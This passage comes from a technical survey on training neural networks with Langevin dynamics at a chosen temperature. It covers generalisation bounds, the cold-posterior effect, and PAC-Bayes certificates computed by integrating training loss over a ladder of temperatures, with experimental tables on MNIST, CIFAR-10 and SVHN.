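so that a step taken long ago counts for little. The stationary distribution of the training algorithm does not appear, and nothing requires it to exist. Dupuis and colleagues use the method to recover bounds for SGLD and to obtain new ones for SGD and for a form of gradient descent with injected noise.

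The guarantee applies to the randomly timed process, so at t = 10,000 it bounds an average of the gap over runs of roughly 9,800 to 10,200 steps. The bound also depends on the path again, since Δ_S contains the gradients or some bound on them. The reference has to forget quickly and still move much as training does. These aims conflict, because a strong pull towards the origin makes the reference forget quickly but resemble training less.

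## Choosing the temperature

At β = 0 the generalisation gap is zero on average, but the network has learned nothing. Raising the temperature lowers the guaranteed gap and usually raises the training error, so a good β keeps their sum small, and with it the error on new data.

### What the noise costs

Two earlier results put numbers on the trade-off. Near a minimum where the loss curves in q directions, the noise raises the average training loss by q/(2β), and for a loss in [0,1] the average gap is at most β/(2n). Together the two costs come to

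$$\frac{q}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2n},$$

which is smallest at β = √(qn), where it equals √(q/n).

With n = 50,000 and q = 500, the best β is 5,000, or n/10, and the noise and the gap contribute 0.05 each. With q = 50,000, the best β is n and the total is 1, which is vacuous. This is only a rough guide, since a quadratic loss is not bounded, but it suggests that the best β depends much more on the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights than on the total number of weights, because flat directions add nothing to the training loss.

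### Linear regression, where the noise is cheap

Harel and colleagues work out the trade-off for linear regression with d weights. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and the loss is half the squared error. The prior has variance 1/d per weight, as in standard initialisation. The Gibbs distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the least-squares solution with weight decay. When β is much larger than d, the average losses are approximately

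$$\begin{aligned}\text{training: }&\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1-\frac dn\right)+\frac{d}{2\beta},\\ \text{new data: }&\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac d2\left(\frac1\beta+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-d-1}.\end{aligned}$$

The injected noise adds about d/(2β) to both losses, which matches the general estimate q/(2β) with q = d. With d = 10, n = 50,000, σ² = 1 and β = 500, the training loss rises from 0.4999 to 0.5099 and the loss on new data from 0.5001 to 0.5101. If the true weight vector has length 1, as Harel and colleagues assume, the mean loss before training is 1.5. Their second-law bound then limits the gap between training error and error on new data to 0.087 with 99% probability, for any error measure between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of predictions that miss by more than one unit.

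The actual gap in the loss is about σ²d/n = 0.0002 with or without the noise. The noise therefore makes a small gap provable while adding 0.01 to the loss, but it does not improve generalisation here. The example also needs d to be much smaller than n, where counting weights would give a good bound as well. It shows that a β between d and n can add little to the loss, but not whether the same holds for a network that can fit random labels.

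### Image classifiers and parity

Harel and colleagues tested that case with SGLD on three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They split each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five, so guessing has an error of 50%. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 128 units for 60 epochs, using about 366,000 weights for 60,000 images. For SVHN, they trained a convolutional network with about 1.2 million weights for 80 epochs.

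The guarantee in the table is the measured training error plus the second-law bound on the gap, which holds with 99% probability. All entries are percentages.

| β | MNIST test error | MNIST guarantee | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST guarantee | SVHN test error | SVHN guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 11.6 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 0.15n | 4.9 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
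| 0.4n | 3.6 | 40.9 | 7.2 | 49.0 | 3.7 | 39.1 |
| 0.7n | 2.8 | 52.5 | 6.9 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 50.7 |
| n | 2.8 | 61.9 | 6.8 | 72.7 | 3.4 | 60.1 |
| 2n | 2.6 | 86.2 | 6.7 | 99.7 | 3.7 | 84.1 |

If we interpolate between rows, the guarantee becomes vacuous at about 0.4n on Fashion-MNIST, 0.6n on MNIST and 0.7n on SVHN. This happens earliest on Fashion-MNIST because the untrained network had a higher mean loss on it, about 0.91, compared with 0.73 and 0.69 on the other two. The coin-flip form of the PAC-Bayes bound is somewhat tighter. On MNIST it lowers the first four guarantees to about 18%, 22%, 33% and 45%, so the one at 0.7n is no longer vacuous.

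The best guarantee and the lowest test error occur at very different temperatures. On SVHN, the best guarantee is 13%, from the hottest run (β = 0.01n), where the test error is 10.3%. The lowest test error is 3.4%, at β = n, where the guarantee is worse than guessing. Choosing β by the guarantee would roughly triple the test error. The bound is also very loose. At β = n on MNIST, the measured generalisation gap is 1.2 percentage points, while the bound is 60 points.

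It is valid to choose the best of several temperatures after seeing the results, and doing so barely loosens the bounds. For seven temperatures, replacing δ by δ/7 in each bound adds 1.9 nats to a numerator that is already several hundred nats at the hottest setting.

The noise had a benefit apart from the bound. On Fashion-MNIST without injected noise, the network had a training error of 2.5% and a test error of 6.8%. At β = n the training error was 5.3% and the test error was still 6.8%, so the training error was a better indicator of performance on new data. Harel and colleagues argue that this is useful because the noise keeps the training error high when a task is unlearnable, which warns the user, while still allowing both errors to stay low when the task is learnable.

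These guarantees are approximate because SGLD takes finite steps and because the theorem assumes a twice-differentiable loss, which ReLU networks do not have.

In a fourth experiment, the inputs were 70-bit strings and the label was the parity of three randomly chosen bits. The network overfitted when β was n² or more and did better when β was between 1.5n and 12n. Harel and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds in several cases, but if the untrained loss here was about ln 2, as on SVHN, the bound on the gap would be below 0.5 only for β below 0.72n, which is outside the range where the network did better.

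### A convergence theorem for wide networks

In October 2026 Tsipory and colleagues proved that Langevin dynamics with weight decay can train wide networks to a low loss. They consider networks with one output, smooth activations, squared loss, and hidden layers of equal width m, with an initial distribution that matches the weight decay. The labels need only be bounded. The inputs must differ sufficiently from each other, as measured by λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix whose entries are the expected products of a random first-layer unit's outputs on two training inputs. λ₁ is zero if two inputs coincide.

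The theorem needs β to be at least of order n/λ₁ and m to be at least of order βn/λ₁, up to logarithms. The mean training loss then falls exponentially to a floor,

$$\mathbb{E}\hat L_t\le(\mathbb{E}\hat L_0-L_\infty)\,e^{-c\lambda_1mt/n}+L_\infty.$$

For one hidden layer in the standard parameterisation, with λ₁ treated as a constant, the floor is

$$L_\infty\approx\beta\,e^{-cm/(\beta n\ln n)}+\frac n\beta.$$

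For deeper networks the last term is n²/β. The rate of decay does not depend on β, unlike the mixing rates discussed earlier.

The proof tracks the neural tangent kernel, the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on pairs of training examples. As long as its smallest eigenvalue stays large, gradient descent reduces the error on every example. At random initial weights, the eigenvalue is large except with probability ε, which is of order exp(−cm/(n ln n)). Training moves the weights, so the eigenvalue must also be large later. Tsipory and colleagues use a version of the second law to show that an event of probability ε at the start has a probability of order ε^(c/β) at any later time, for some constant c. This is why the exponent in the floor contains 1/β and the width must grow with β.

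The term n/β can be interpreted by counting curved directions. A network that can fit any n labels has about n of them, and setting q = n in q/(2β) gives n/(2β). At β = n this equals 1/2, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero when the labels are ±1. The network fits arbitrary labels well only when β is well above n.

The required widths are impractical. For n = 50,000 and β = n, a network with one hidden layer needs about n² = 2.5 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. A deeper network needs β of order n² and a width of order n³. Tsipory and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer at β = 10n, 50n and 100n. The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. The network's gradients turned far from their initial directions, so it was not in the "lazy" regime, where a network behaves like its linear approximation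 at initialisation.

### Random labels, and the room left for learnable data

The bounds in the previous two sections that lead to β/(2n) or βL₀/(2n) do not depend on the labels, and the convergence theorem holds for any bounded labels, including coin flips. Tsipory and colleagues conclude that no theorem this general could guarantee a low training loss when β grows more slowly than n, because such a theorem would imply that networks can predict coin flips.

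Their argument is asymptotic, and the bound can shrink very slowly as n grows. In their example, β = n^0.99, the second-law bound tends to zero. With an untrained loss of 1, however, it is 0.67 at n = 50,000 and reaches 0.1 only at about n = 10¹⁷⁰.

A version without limits is easy to derive. With labels of ±1, every misclassified example has a squared error of at least 1, so the training error is at most twice the training loss. The theorem therefore guarantees an average training error of at most 2L∞. On coin-flip labels the true error is 1/2, which makes the gap at least 1/2 − 2L∞. A bound that ignores the labels must be at least this large for true labels too. Adding the two guarantees gives

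$$2L_\infty+\left(\tfrac12-2L_\infty\right)=\tfrac12.$$

Combining the theorem with a label-blind bound can thus never certify anything better than guessing, however much anyone improves the constants in either.

Label-blind bounds can still be useful where the theorem applies. Suppose that L∞ is 0.1, so that the bound is at least 0.3, and that the measured training error on the true labels is 2%. The certificate could then be as low as 32%. The measured error provides information about the labels that the theorem does not use. As L∞ tends to zero, however, the bound tends to at least 1/2, and even a training error of zero cannot make the certificate useful.

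A network can learn real labels at temperatures too high for it to memorise random ones. The second-law bound implies that a network cannot fit random binary labels perfectly unless β is at least about 0.69n/L₀, where L₀ is the untrained loss. On MNIST, the training error was already 5% at β = 0.15n. The simplified model of binary classification in the section on the Gibbs distribution fitted its true labels at β = 400 but random ones only at 69,000. A convergence theorem for the temperatures in between would have to assume something about the labels, as Tsipory and colleagues acknowledge.

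### Which temperature predicts best

Bayesian statistics suggests β = n, provided the prior and the likelihood are right. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues challenged this by sampling image and text classifiers with minibatch Langevin methods. At the Bayesian temperature the samples predicted worse than a network trained by ordinary SGD. Lowering the temperature improved the predictions, an improvement known as the cold-posterior effect. The paper divided the whole log-posterior by a temperature T below 1, so in the units used here β was n/T and the variance of the Gaussian prior was multiplied by T.

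Aitchison (2021) suggested that the effect comes from the curation of datasets such as CIFAR-10, which keep only images whose label several annotators agree on. Each such label is worth several observations, so β = n undercounts the evidence. Izmailov and colleagues, in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study described earlier, found little sign of the effect and attributed earlier reports of it largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. Noci and colleagues (2021) found that curation, augmentation and a poor prior could each produce the effect alone. Yijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that cooling can help only if the posterior at β = n underfits.

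The effect therefore occurs in some settings but is not a general property of networks. Its size depends on the prior, the likelihood and how the images were prepared, so anyone who wants the lowest test error has to compare temperatures on held-out data.

Zambon and colleagues found the opposite of a cold-posterior effect in their million-weight network. They trained it on synthetic data in which each class had a reference pattern of 100 binary values, and each example was a copy of its class's pattern with 35.5% of the values flipped on average. About a tenth of the examples were closer to another class's pattern, so the lowest achievable error is about 10%.

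The test error was lowest, at about 11.3%, for β between roughly 0.2n and n. Near β = n the average training loss changed abruptly, as in a phase transition. At β = 2n the network overfitted, with a training error of 1.4% and a test error of 17%. Adam reached a test error of 11.2%, but it needed a validation set to decide when to stop, and without early stopping its test error rose markedly. Zambon and colleagues suggest that sampling at an intermediate temperature could replace early stopping.

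Someone still has to find that temperature. Zambon and colleagues say the intermediate range spans several orders of magnitude, but the flat minimum they report covers a factor of five. They also kept the weight-decay coefficient fixed, so the prior narrowed as β rose, and their results do not separate the effects of temperature and the prior.

The tests on the ordinary ten-class MNIST task used β = 2 × 10⁶, about 33n. A fully connected network reached a test error of 1.89% (1.87% with Adam), and a convolutional network reached 0.82% (0.62% with Adam). These are the lowest test errors at any point in each run, so they measure how well the sampler works as an optimiser but not its test error at equilibrium.

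### Label noise calls for more heat

Misleading examples may explain why Zambon and colleagues saw harm from cooling where Wenzel and colleagues saw gains. The PAC-Bayes analysis by Zhu and colleagues makes the effect of label noise exact in the worst case. Their rule, described earlier, gives the KL divergence from the prior a weight of λ, and its Gibbs solution has

$$\beta=\frac n\lambda\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

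where p is the solution's own average training error. Suppose, as before, that some distribution close to the prior has a true error of 10%. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues then give the following worst cases as n grows, over all priors and data sources:

| λ | Worst-case error on new data | Training error in that case | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 0 | grows faster than n |
| 1 | 28% | 0 | grows faster than n |
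| 2 | 17% | 3.8% | 1.6n |
| 5 | 12% | 7.8% | 0.5n |

Overfitting here is gradual. Halving β twice more would bring the error closer to 10%. To reach 10%, λ must grow with n, but more slowly than n/ln n. If λ grows faster than n, the rule barely moves from the prior and so underfits. The best choice of λ is about √(n/(K + log₂ n)), where K is the divergence of the good distribution from the prior in bits. With n = 50,000 and K = 10, this gives λ ≈ 44. If the training error is near 10%, β is then about 2,500, or 0.05n.

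Zhu and colleagues prove that λ = 1 gives the posterior obtained by estimating the label-noise rate from the data and then treating the estimate as known. A fixed prior on the noise rate gives the same result as n grows. To avoid overfitting in the worst case, the prior on the noise must change with the sample size, which departs from ordinary Bayesian practice. The worst cases rely on specially constructed priors over predictors, with very many bad predictors that fit by luck. Real networks may be far from these cases, and the image classifiers of Harel and colleagues lost little or nothing at β = n.

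### When noise also helps optimisation

Noise can lower the training loss by freeing a run from a poor minimum, although all the calculations so far assume that it raises the loss. Ge, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, simulated sparse linear regression with 1,200 examples and 60 weights, of which four were truly nonzero. With a non-convex penalty on the weights, a noiseless run got stuck at a solution whose active weights were too small, and adding noise with 1/β = 0.3 gave lower errors. With a convex penalty, where there are no poor minima to escape, the noiseless run was best.

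Ge and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess error of deep regression networks trained with SGLD. Its stochastic term is proportional to β times the accumulated squared gradients, divided by n, so its explicit dependence on β favours more noise. But noise also raises the training loss, and the bound leaves this out by assuming, without proof, that the optimisation error is at most of order p/n, where p is the number of weights. Lowering the training loss by a fixed amount makes the stochastic term at least of order β/n, while in a quadratic valley with q curved directions, the noise adds q/(2β) to the loss at equilibrium. The sum of these two terms is at least of order √(q/n), which exceeds p/n unless q is at most of order p²/n. With p = 1,000 and n = 50,000, that allows only about 20 curved directions.

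## Computing a bound for a trained network from its training errors

At low temperature, a PAC-Bayes bound is useful only if its KL term, KL(G‖π), depends on the labels. Maurer and colleagues obtain the partition function in that term from an easily measured quantity, the average training loss of networks trained at a series of higher temperatures.

### The partition function as an area

Let γ stand for any inverse temperature between 0 and the value β of interest. Differentiating the free energy gives

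$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\left(-\ln Z_\gamma\right)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[\hat L(w)\,e^{-\gamma\hat L(w)}\right]}{Z_\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim G_\gamma}[\hat L(w)].$$

The factor exp(−γL̂)/Z turns the prior into the Gibbs distribution at γ, so the derivative is the mean training loss at that temperature. Since Z is 1 at γ = 0, the free energy starts at zero, and integrating gives

$$-\ln Z_\beta=\int_0^\beta\mathbb{E}_{G_\gamma}[\hat L]\,d\gamma.$$

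Statisticians call this thermodynamic integration. As KL(G‖π) equals −ln Z minus β times the mean training loss at β,

$$\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,\pi)=\int_0^\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{G_\gamma}[\hat L]-\mathbb{E}_{G_\beta}[\hat L]\right)d\gamma.$$

If we plot the mean training loss against γ, the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The slope of the curve is minus the variance of the training loss under the Gibbs distribution, so the curve never rises.

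In the three-setting model from the first section, the free energy at β = 20 is 1.71, so the mean loss averages 0.0855 as β goes from 0 to 20. At β = 20 the mean loss is 0.045. The difference between these two values, multiplied by 20, gives the 0.81 nats found earlier.

For a single network drawn from the Gibbs distribution, the log-ratio of densities is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at that network's training loss. If that loss is zero, this is the whole area under the curve.

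A quadratic loss allows an exact check. Take d weights with L̂ = a‖w‖²/2 and a Gaussian prior of variance s² for each weight. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{G_\gamma}[\hat L]&=\frac d2\cdot\frac{as^2}{1+\gamma as^2},\\
-\ln Z_\beta&=\frac d2\ln(1+\beta as^2),\\
\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,\pi)&=\frac d2\left[\ln(1+\beta as^2)-\frac{\beta as^2}{1+\beta as^2}\right].
\end{aligned}$$

With d = 100 and βas² = 9, the area under the curve is 115 nats and the rectangle below the final height is 45, so the divergence is 50 × (ln 10 − 0.9), or about 70 nats. The second-law bound uses β times the initial loss, which is 450 nats. This treats the loss as constant up to β, but in this example it has already fallen to a quarter of its initial value by β/3.

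### The procedure

To get a bound at inverse temperature β:

1. Fix the prior, and choose a training loss with a bounded range. Networks drawn from near the prior can have an enormous cross-entropy, which would inflate the start of the curve.
2. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = β.
3. Run SGLD at each rung, with injected noise of variance 2η/βₖ per step and a weight-decay coefficient inversely proportional to βₖ, so that every rung has the same prior. At β₀ = 0, simply sample from the prior.
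4. Average the training loss along each run after it has levelled off. Maurer and colleagues stop a run when a slow running average of the loss stops falling, but never before 4,000 steps.
5. Multiply the average loss at each rung by the distance to the next rung, add up these rectangles, and subtract β times the average loss at β. Call the result A.
6. Use A as the KL term in the coin-flip form of the PAC-Bayes bound, and solve for the largest true error q that satisfies

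$$\kappa(\text{training error at }\beta,\;q)\le\frac{A+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Each rectangle takes its height from the hotter end of its interval. Because the curve never rises as the temperature falls, the sum never underestimates the area, so widely spaced temperatures loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. The bound is tighter when the temperatures are closest together at the hot end, where the loss falls fastest. In the quadratic example, the exact area is 70 nats. One rectangle gives 405, ten of equal width give 94, and ten that are each 26% wider than the last, starting from the hot end, give 85.

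### Why the curve separates true labels from random ones

Two networks that both fit their training data perfectly at β can have very different curves of training error up to that point. In the extreme case, shown by the simplified model of binary classification used earlier, the mean training error drops from 0.5 to zero at β = 400 with true labels and at about 69,000 with random ones, so the areas under the curves are the 200 and 34,657 nats found earlier.

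Real networks show the same pattern less sharply. Maurer and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 8,000 MNIST digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. With true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.1 at β = 1,000. With random labels, it reached 0.1 only at about β = 64,000.

The PAC-Bayes theorem sets a minimum KL term for that late descent. A classifier of random labels has a true error of one half, so at a training error of 0.1 the theorem (with δ = 0.01) can hold only if the KL term is at least 2,935 nats. For the true labels, Maurer and colleagues report a bound of 8.6% at β = 64,000, which corresponds to a KL term of at most 710 nats.

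### A sharper second-law bound

The same integral improves the second-law bound for a run that starts from the prior but has not yet mixed. Harel and colleagues allowed for the possibility that KL(p_t‖G), where p_t is the distribution of the weights at time t, stays at its initial value. Maurer and colleagues keep track of how much of that value remains. Writing λ_t for the ratio of KL(p_t‖G) to KL(π‖G), and L₀ again for the mean training loss before training, they get

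$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)\le\lambda_t\,\beta L_0+(1-\lambda_t)\int_0^\beta\mathbb{E}_{G_\gamma}[\hat L]\,d\gamma.$$

At the start λ_t is 1 and the bound is βL₀. By the second law λ_t never rises, so the bound can only move towards the area under the curve, which is at most βL₀. In the quadratic example the bound starts at 450 nats and ends at 115. After 1/a units of training time, λ_t is at most 0.11 by the log-Sobolev inequality, and the bound is 151 nats.

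The new bound can be much tighter even when mixing is far from complete. In the simplified classification model at β = 100,000, βL₀ is 50,000 nats, so the bound that uses it is vacuous. Suppose a run with true labels is still 1,000 nats from the Gibbs distribution. Then λ_t is 0.02 and the new bound is about 1,200 nats, which limits the true error to 2.4% if the network fits 50,000 examples perfectly.

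Nobody can measure λ_t in a network. A guaranteed value requires the log-Sobolev constant, and when the loss has several valleys, the resulting bound can stay close to the original one for any practical run length.

### What the experiments found

Maurer and colleagues tested the procedure on two-class versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles) and SVHN. They used only 2,000 to 8,000 training images because the method takes a lot of computation. Their main sequence of inverse temperatures is 0, 500, 1,000 and then doubles up to 64,000, which is 8n for 8,000 images. They run the sequence once with true labels and once with random ones. The prior is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 for each weight, the step size is 0.01 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10, and δ is 0.01.

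The table gives their results for true labels and 8,000 images. To correct each bound, they multiply the area A by a calibration factor, which the next subsection explains.

| Data | Network | Calibration factor | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | three hidden layers | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
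| MNIST | LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | three hidden layers | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% |

Every bound lies above the test error, and at β = 64,000 all of them are better than guessing. (On CIFAR-10, always answering "animal" gives an error of 40%.) No label-blind bound can beat guessing at a temperature where the network also fits random labels. For both datasets, the bound at β = 1,000 ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This is some evidence that training errors at high temperature can predict generalisation at low temperature, although three networks per dataset is a small sample.

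The pattern held on SVHN, with full-batch gradients instead of minibatches, and with a different bounded loss. Bounds for single networks, rather than averages over the distribution, also behaved well but fluctuated from rung to rung.

Maurer and colleagues trained on the full ten-class MNIST dataset and compared their results with earlier certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021). Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with a separate mean and variance for each weight, by minimising a PAC-Bayes objective directly. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, so these certificates need no partition function. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried four objectives; the table shows the one with the tightest certificate and the one with the lowest test error.

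| Network | Training method | Training error | Test error | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, tightest certificate | 9.5% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | Gaussian, lowest test error | 2.4% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| Fully connected | SGLD with the temperature integral | 1.2% | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Convolutional | Gaussian, tightest certificate | 5.4% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
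| Convolutional | Gaussian, lowest test error | 1.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| Convolutional | SGLD with the temperature integral | 0.3% | 1.8% | 20.3% |

With the Gaussian method, a user has to choose between an accurate network and a tight bound. SGLD gives both, though its bound is only slightly better for the convolutional network. For the fully connected network, SGLD gets a lower bound than the tightest Gaussian one because its training error is one eighth as large. Its KL term is actually larger, at about 14,000 nats compared with about 8,300 when both are calculated by inverting the coin-flip bound.

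Unlike the Gaussian certificates, the SGLD bounds are not guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Maurer and colleagues also do not report β or the calibration factor for the ten-class runs, and they define the factor only for two classes.

### Why the reported bounds are heuristic

The procedure would give a rigorous bound if the runs sampled the Gibbs distributions exactly. SGLD does not, so the average losses at the rungs may be wrong. The distribution it samples at the top of the ladder also has some divergence from the Gibbs distribution, which the bound should include.

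The first error may well be harmless. In the quadratic example of the second section, a finite step size makes the samples too spread out and so raises the average loss, which enlarges the rectangles. The second error has no such safe direction, and Maurer and colleagues calculate what controlling it would take. A known theorem for full-batch Langevin steps bounds the leftover divergence by roughly 8ηdβR²/α, where d is the number of weights, R the largest curvature of the loss and α the log-Sobolev constant. For the analysis to tell the Gibbs distribution at β from the one at 2β, this has to be smaller than the divergence between the two, which is at most β times the mean training loss. Hence

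$$\frac{8\eta dR^2}{\alpha}<\mathbb{E}_{G_\beta}[\hat L]\le1.$$

The smallest network has 392,500 weights. Even with the generous choice R = α = 1, the theorem requires η to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The actual steps were more than 15,000 times larger than this limit. With a step size at the limit and β = 64,000, the theorem guarantees only that the divergence shrinks by a factor of e every 2 × 10¹¹ steps.

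To calibrate the bound, the same network is trained with the same settings on the same images with random labels, and the area Ā is computed for that run. In a two-class problem the true error on random labels is exactly one half, so r is chosen as the smallest factor for which the bound, with rĀ in place of Ā, is at least one half at every rung. The area for the true labels is then multiplied by the same r. The calculation uses only the training images.

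All the reported calibration factors lie between 0.08 and 0.89, so calibration tightened every bound. If LeNet-5 fitted the MNIST training set almost perfectly, removing its factor of 0.08 would raise its bound from 3.8% to about 37%. The bound for the network with two hidden layers would rise from 8.6% to about 11%.

Calibration rests on two assumptions. One is that sampling errors distort both areas in proportion:

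$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{true labels})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{random labels})}=\frac{A}{\bar A},$$

where the divergences are those of the distributions that SGLD actually samples. The other is that the PAC-Bayes theorem is tight on random labels.

Maurer and colleagues support the proportionality by pointing out that the two runs share the network, the images and the algorithm. They also sketch a calculation for Bayesian linear regression, in which the labels affect only a constant term in the divergence and in the area, while the rest grows with the logarithm of β. The equation therefore holds as β goes to infinity, because both sides tend to 1. But the divergence is then about the same for true and random labels, and the method is useful only when the two divergences are very different.

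The tightness assumption is harder to defend. For random labels, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the KL divergence, but calibration needs an upper bound. If a network uses three times as many nats as it needs to fit random labels, the calibration factor and the estimated divergence for the true labels both come out at a third of their correct values. This is a concern for LeNet-5, which fitted the random labels rather poorly, so its lower bound was small and its factor was the smallest of all.

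The proportionality can fail even with perfect sampling, because the rectangles distort early and late drops differently. Suppose the ladder extends to β = 128,000 in the simplified classification model. For the true labels, the first rectangle covers the drop at β = 400 and gives 250 nats instead of 200. For random labels, the drop at 69,000 falls between the rungs at 64,000 and 128,000, and the sum is 64,000 nats instead of 34,657. The calibration factor of 0.54 then reduces the value for the true labels to 135 nats, about a third less than the real divergence.

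Slow mixing causes an error in the same direction. Random labels take longer to fit, so if the stopping rule ends those runs too early, their average losses are too high, which makes Ā too large and r too small.

Despite these worries, no bound fell below the test error in any of the reported settings. The random-label results are not evidence for the method, because calibration forces those bounds to be correct. Across ten random seeds the factor was 0.75 ± 0.02 for MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 for CIFAR-10, so it is reproducible, but it could still be wrong. The calibrated bounds are therefore best read as predictions that have been accurate so far, and the 99% confidence level in the formula no longer applies to them.

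### Earlier attempts

Maurer and colleagues learned only after submitting their work that *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) had used the same integral. That paper samples each rung with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of SGLD, so there is no step-size error to calibrate away, but the chains may still not have converged.

This takes a lot of computation. At each rung they ran four chains of 5,000 draws, with 50 to 750 full-batch gradient steps per draw, which is up to 15 million passes through the data. Their largest network had 118,282 weights. They set β = n for a cross-entropy loss that they had capped and divided by 9.2, which makes β about 0.11n in terms of the ordinary loss.

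On ten-class MNIST, the Gibbs distribution had a bound of 17.6% and a test error of 6.9%. A Gaussian distribution trained on the same bound had a bound of 20.7% and a test error of 12.0%. For classifying digits as odd or even, the bounds were 10.8% for the Gibbs distribution and 16.4% for the Gaussian. As in the comparison above, the Gibbs distribution had the larger divergence (2,000 nats against 1,200 on ten classes), but its training error was low enough to give a lower bound.

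One step of their argument does not hold in general. They replace the rectangles with trapeziums, which join the measured points with straight lines, and claim that this still overestimates the area because the curve is convex. The curve's second derivative is the third central moment of the training loss, which can be negative, so the curve is not always convex. Their proof misses this because it multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. In the simplified classification model, a single trapezium from β = 0 to β = 500 gives an area of 125 nats, but the true area is 200. For a smooth curve like the one in the quadratic example, trapeziums do overestimate the area.

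Ujváry and colleagues also offer a check that avoids the ladder. By the free-energy identity, −ln Z is at most β times the mean training loss of any distribution ρ, plus KL(ρ‖π). Both terms are easy to compute for the trained Gaussian, so using it as ρ gives an upper limit on the divergence of the Gibbs distribution. The resulting bounds are only slightly looser, at 18.8% for ten classes and 11.8% for two. This version needs neither the trapezium rule nor calibration, but it still assumes that the chains sample the Gibbs distribution.

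Before that, researchers had tried to shrink the divergence by moving the prior closer to the trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, studied an optimiser that Chaudhari and colleagues had introduced to find wide valleys of the loss. At each step, Entropy-SGD runs a short SGLD chain around the current weights and moves them towards the chain's average. Dziugaite and Roy proved that this maximises the partition function of a Gibbs distribution whose Gaussian prior is centred on the current weights, which amounts to finding the prior centre that gives the best PAC-Bayes bound.

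That search breaks the theorem's rule that the prior must not depend on the data, and at low temperature Entropy-SGD did overfit random labels. The remedy was to add noise to the search as well, so that the centre depends only weakly on any one training example. The centre is then nearly private in the sense of differential privacy, and a PAC-Bayes theorem still holds with a small penalty. With the inverse temperature of the local Gibbs distribution set to √n, about 245 for MNIST, the penalty adds only 0.002 to the right-hand side of the coin-flip bound.

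A convolutional network with 126,711 weights reached a test error of about 2% on a two-class version of MNIST, with a bound of about 3%. It did not overfit random labels even after thousands of epochs. The bound can be this tight at such a high temperature because the prior centre has already learned the task. But the bound assumes that the search has converged to its private stationary distribution, which is why Dziugaite and Roy call their bounds "optimistic". The test error was also five to ten times that of plain SGD.

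Dziugaite and Roy's companion paper, *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), applied the idea directly to SGLD. A first run at β = 1,000 set the prior centre for ten-class MNIST, and a second run at a lower temperature produced the classifier. The bound was 21% at β = 3,000, where the test error was 12%. It rose to 35% at β = 30,000 and 65% at β = 100,000, while the test error fell to 7% and then 6%. A label-blind bound was already vacuous at β = 30,000.

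The bound loosened so quickly because the partition function was estimated by averaging exp(−βL̂) over 100,000 networks drawn from the prior. The free energy from such an average lies within ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, of β times the lowest loss in the sample. If the weights that fit the data have prior probability e⁻²⁰⁰, as in the simplified classification model, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain none of them, and the free energy estimate keeps growing in proportion to β. The ladder avoids this because each rung samples weights typical of its own temperature.

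The table sets these results on MNIST side by side, with the assumptions on which each bound depends beyond the independence of the examples.

| Method | Classes | Test error | Bound | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gaussian, fully connected (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 10 | 9.2% | 31.6% | none |
| Private prior, β = 3,000 (Dziugaite and Roy) | 10 | 12% | 21% | both SGLD runs have converged |
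| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (Ujváry and colleagues) | 10 | 6.9% | 17.6% | the chains have converged; the curve is convex |
| SGLD ladder, fully connected (Maurer and colleagues) | 10 | 3.4% | 24.7% | calibration on random labels |
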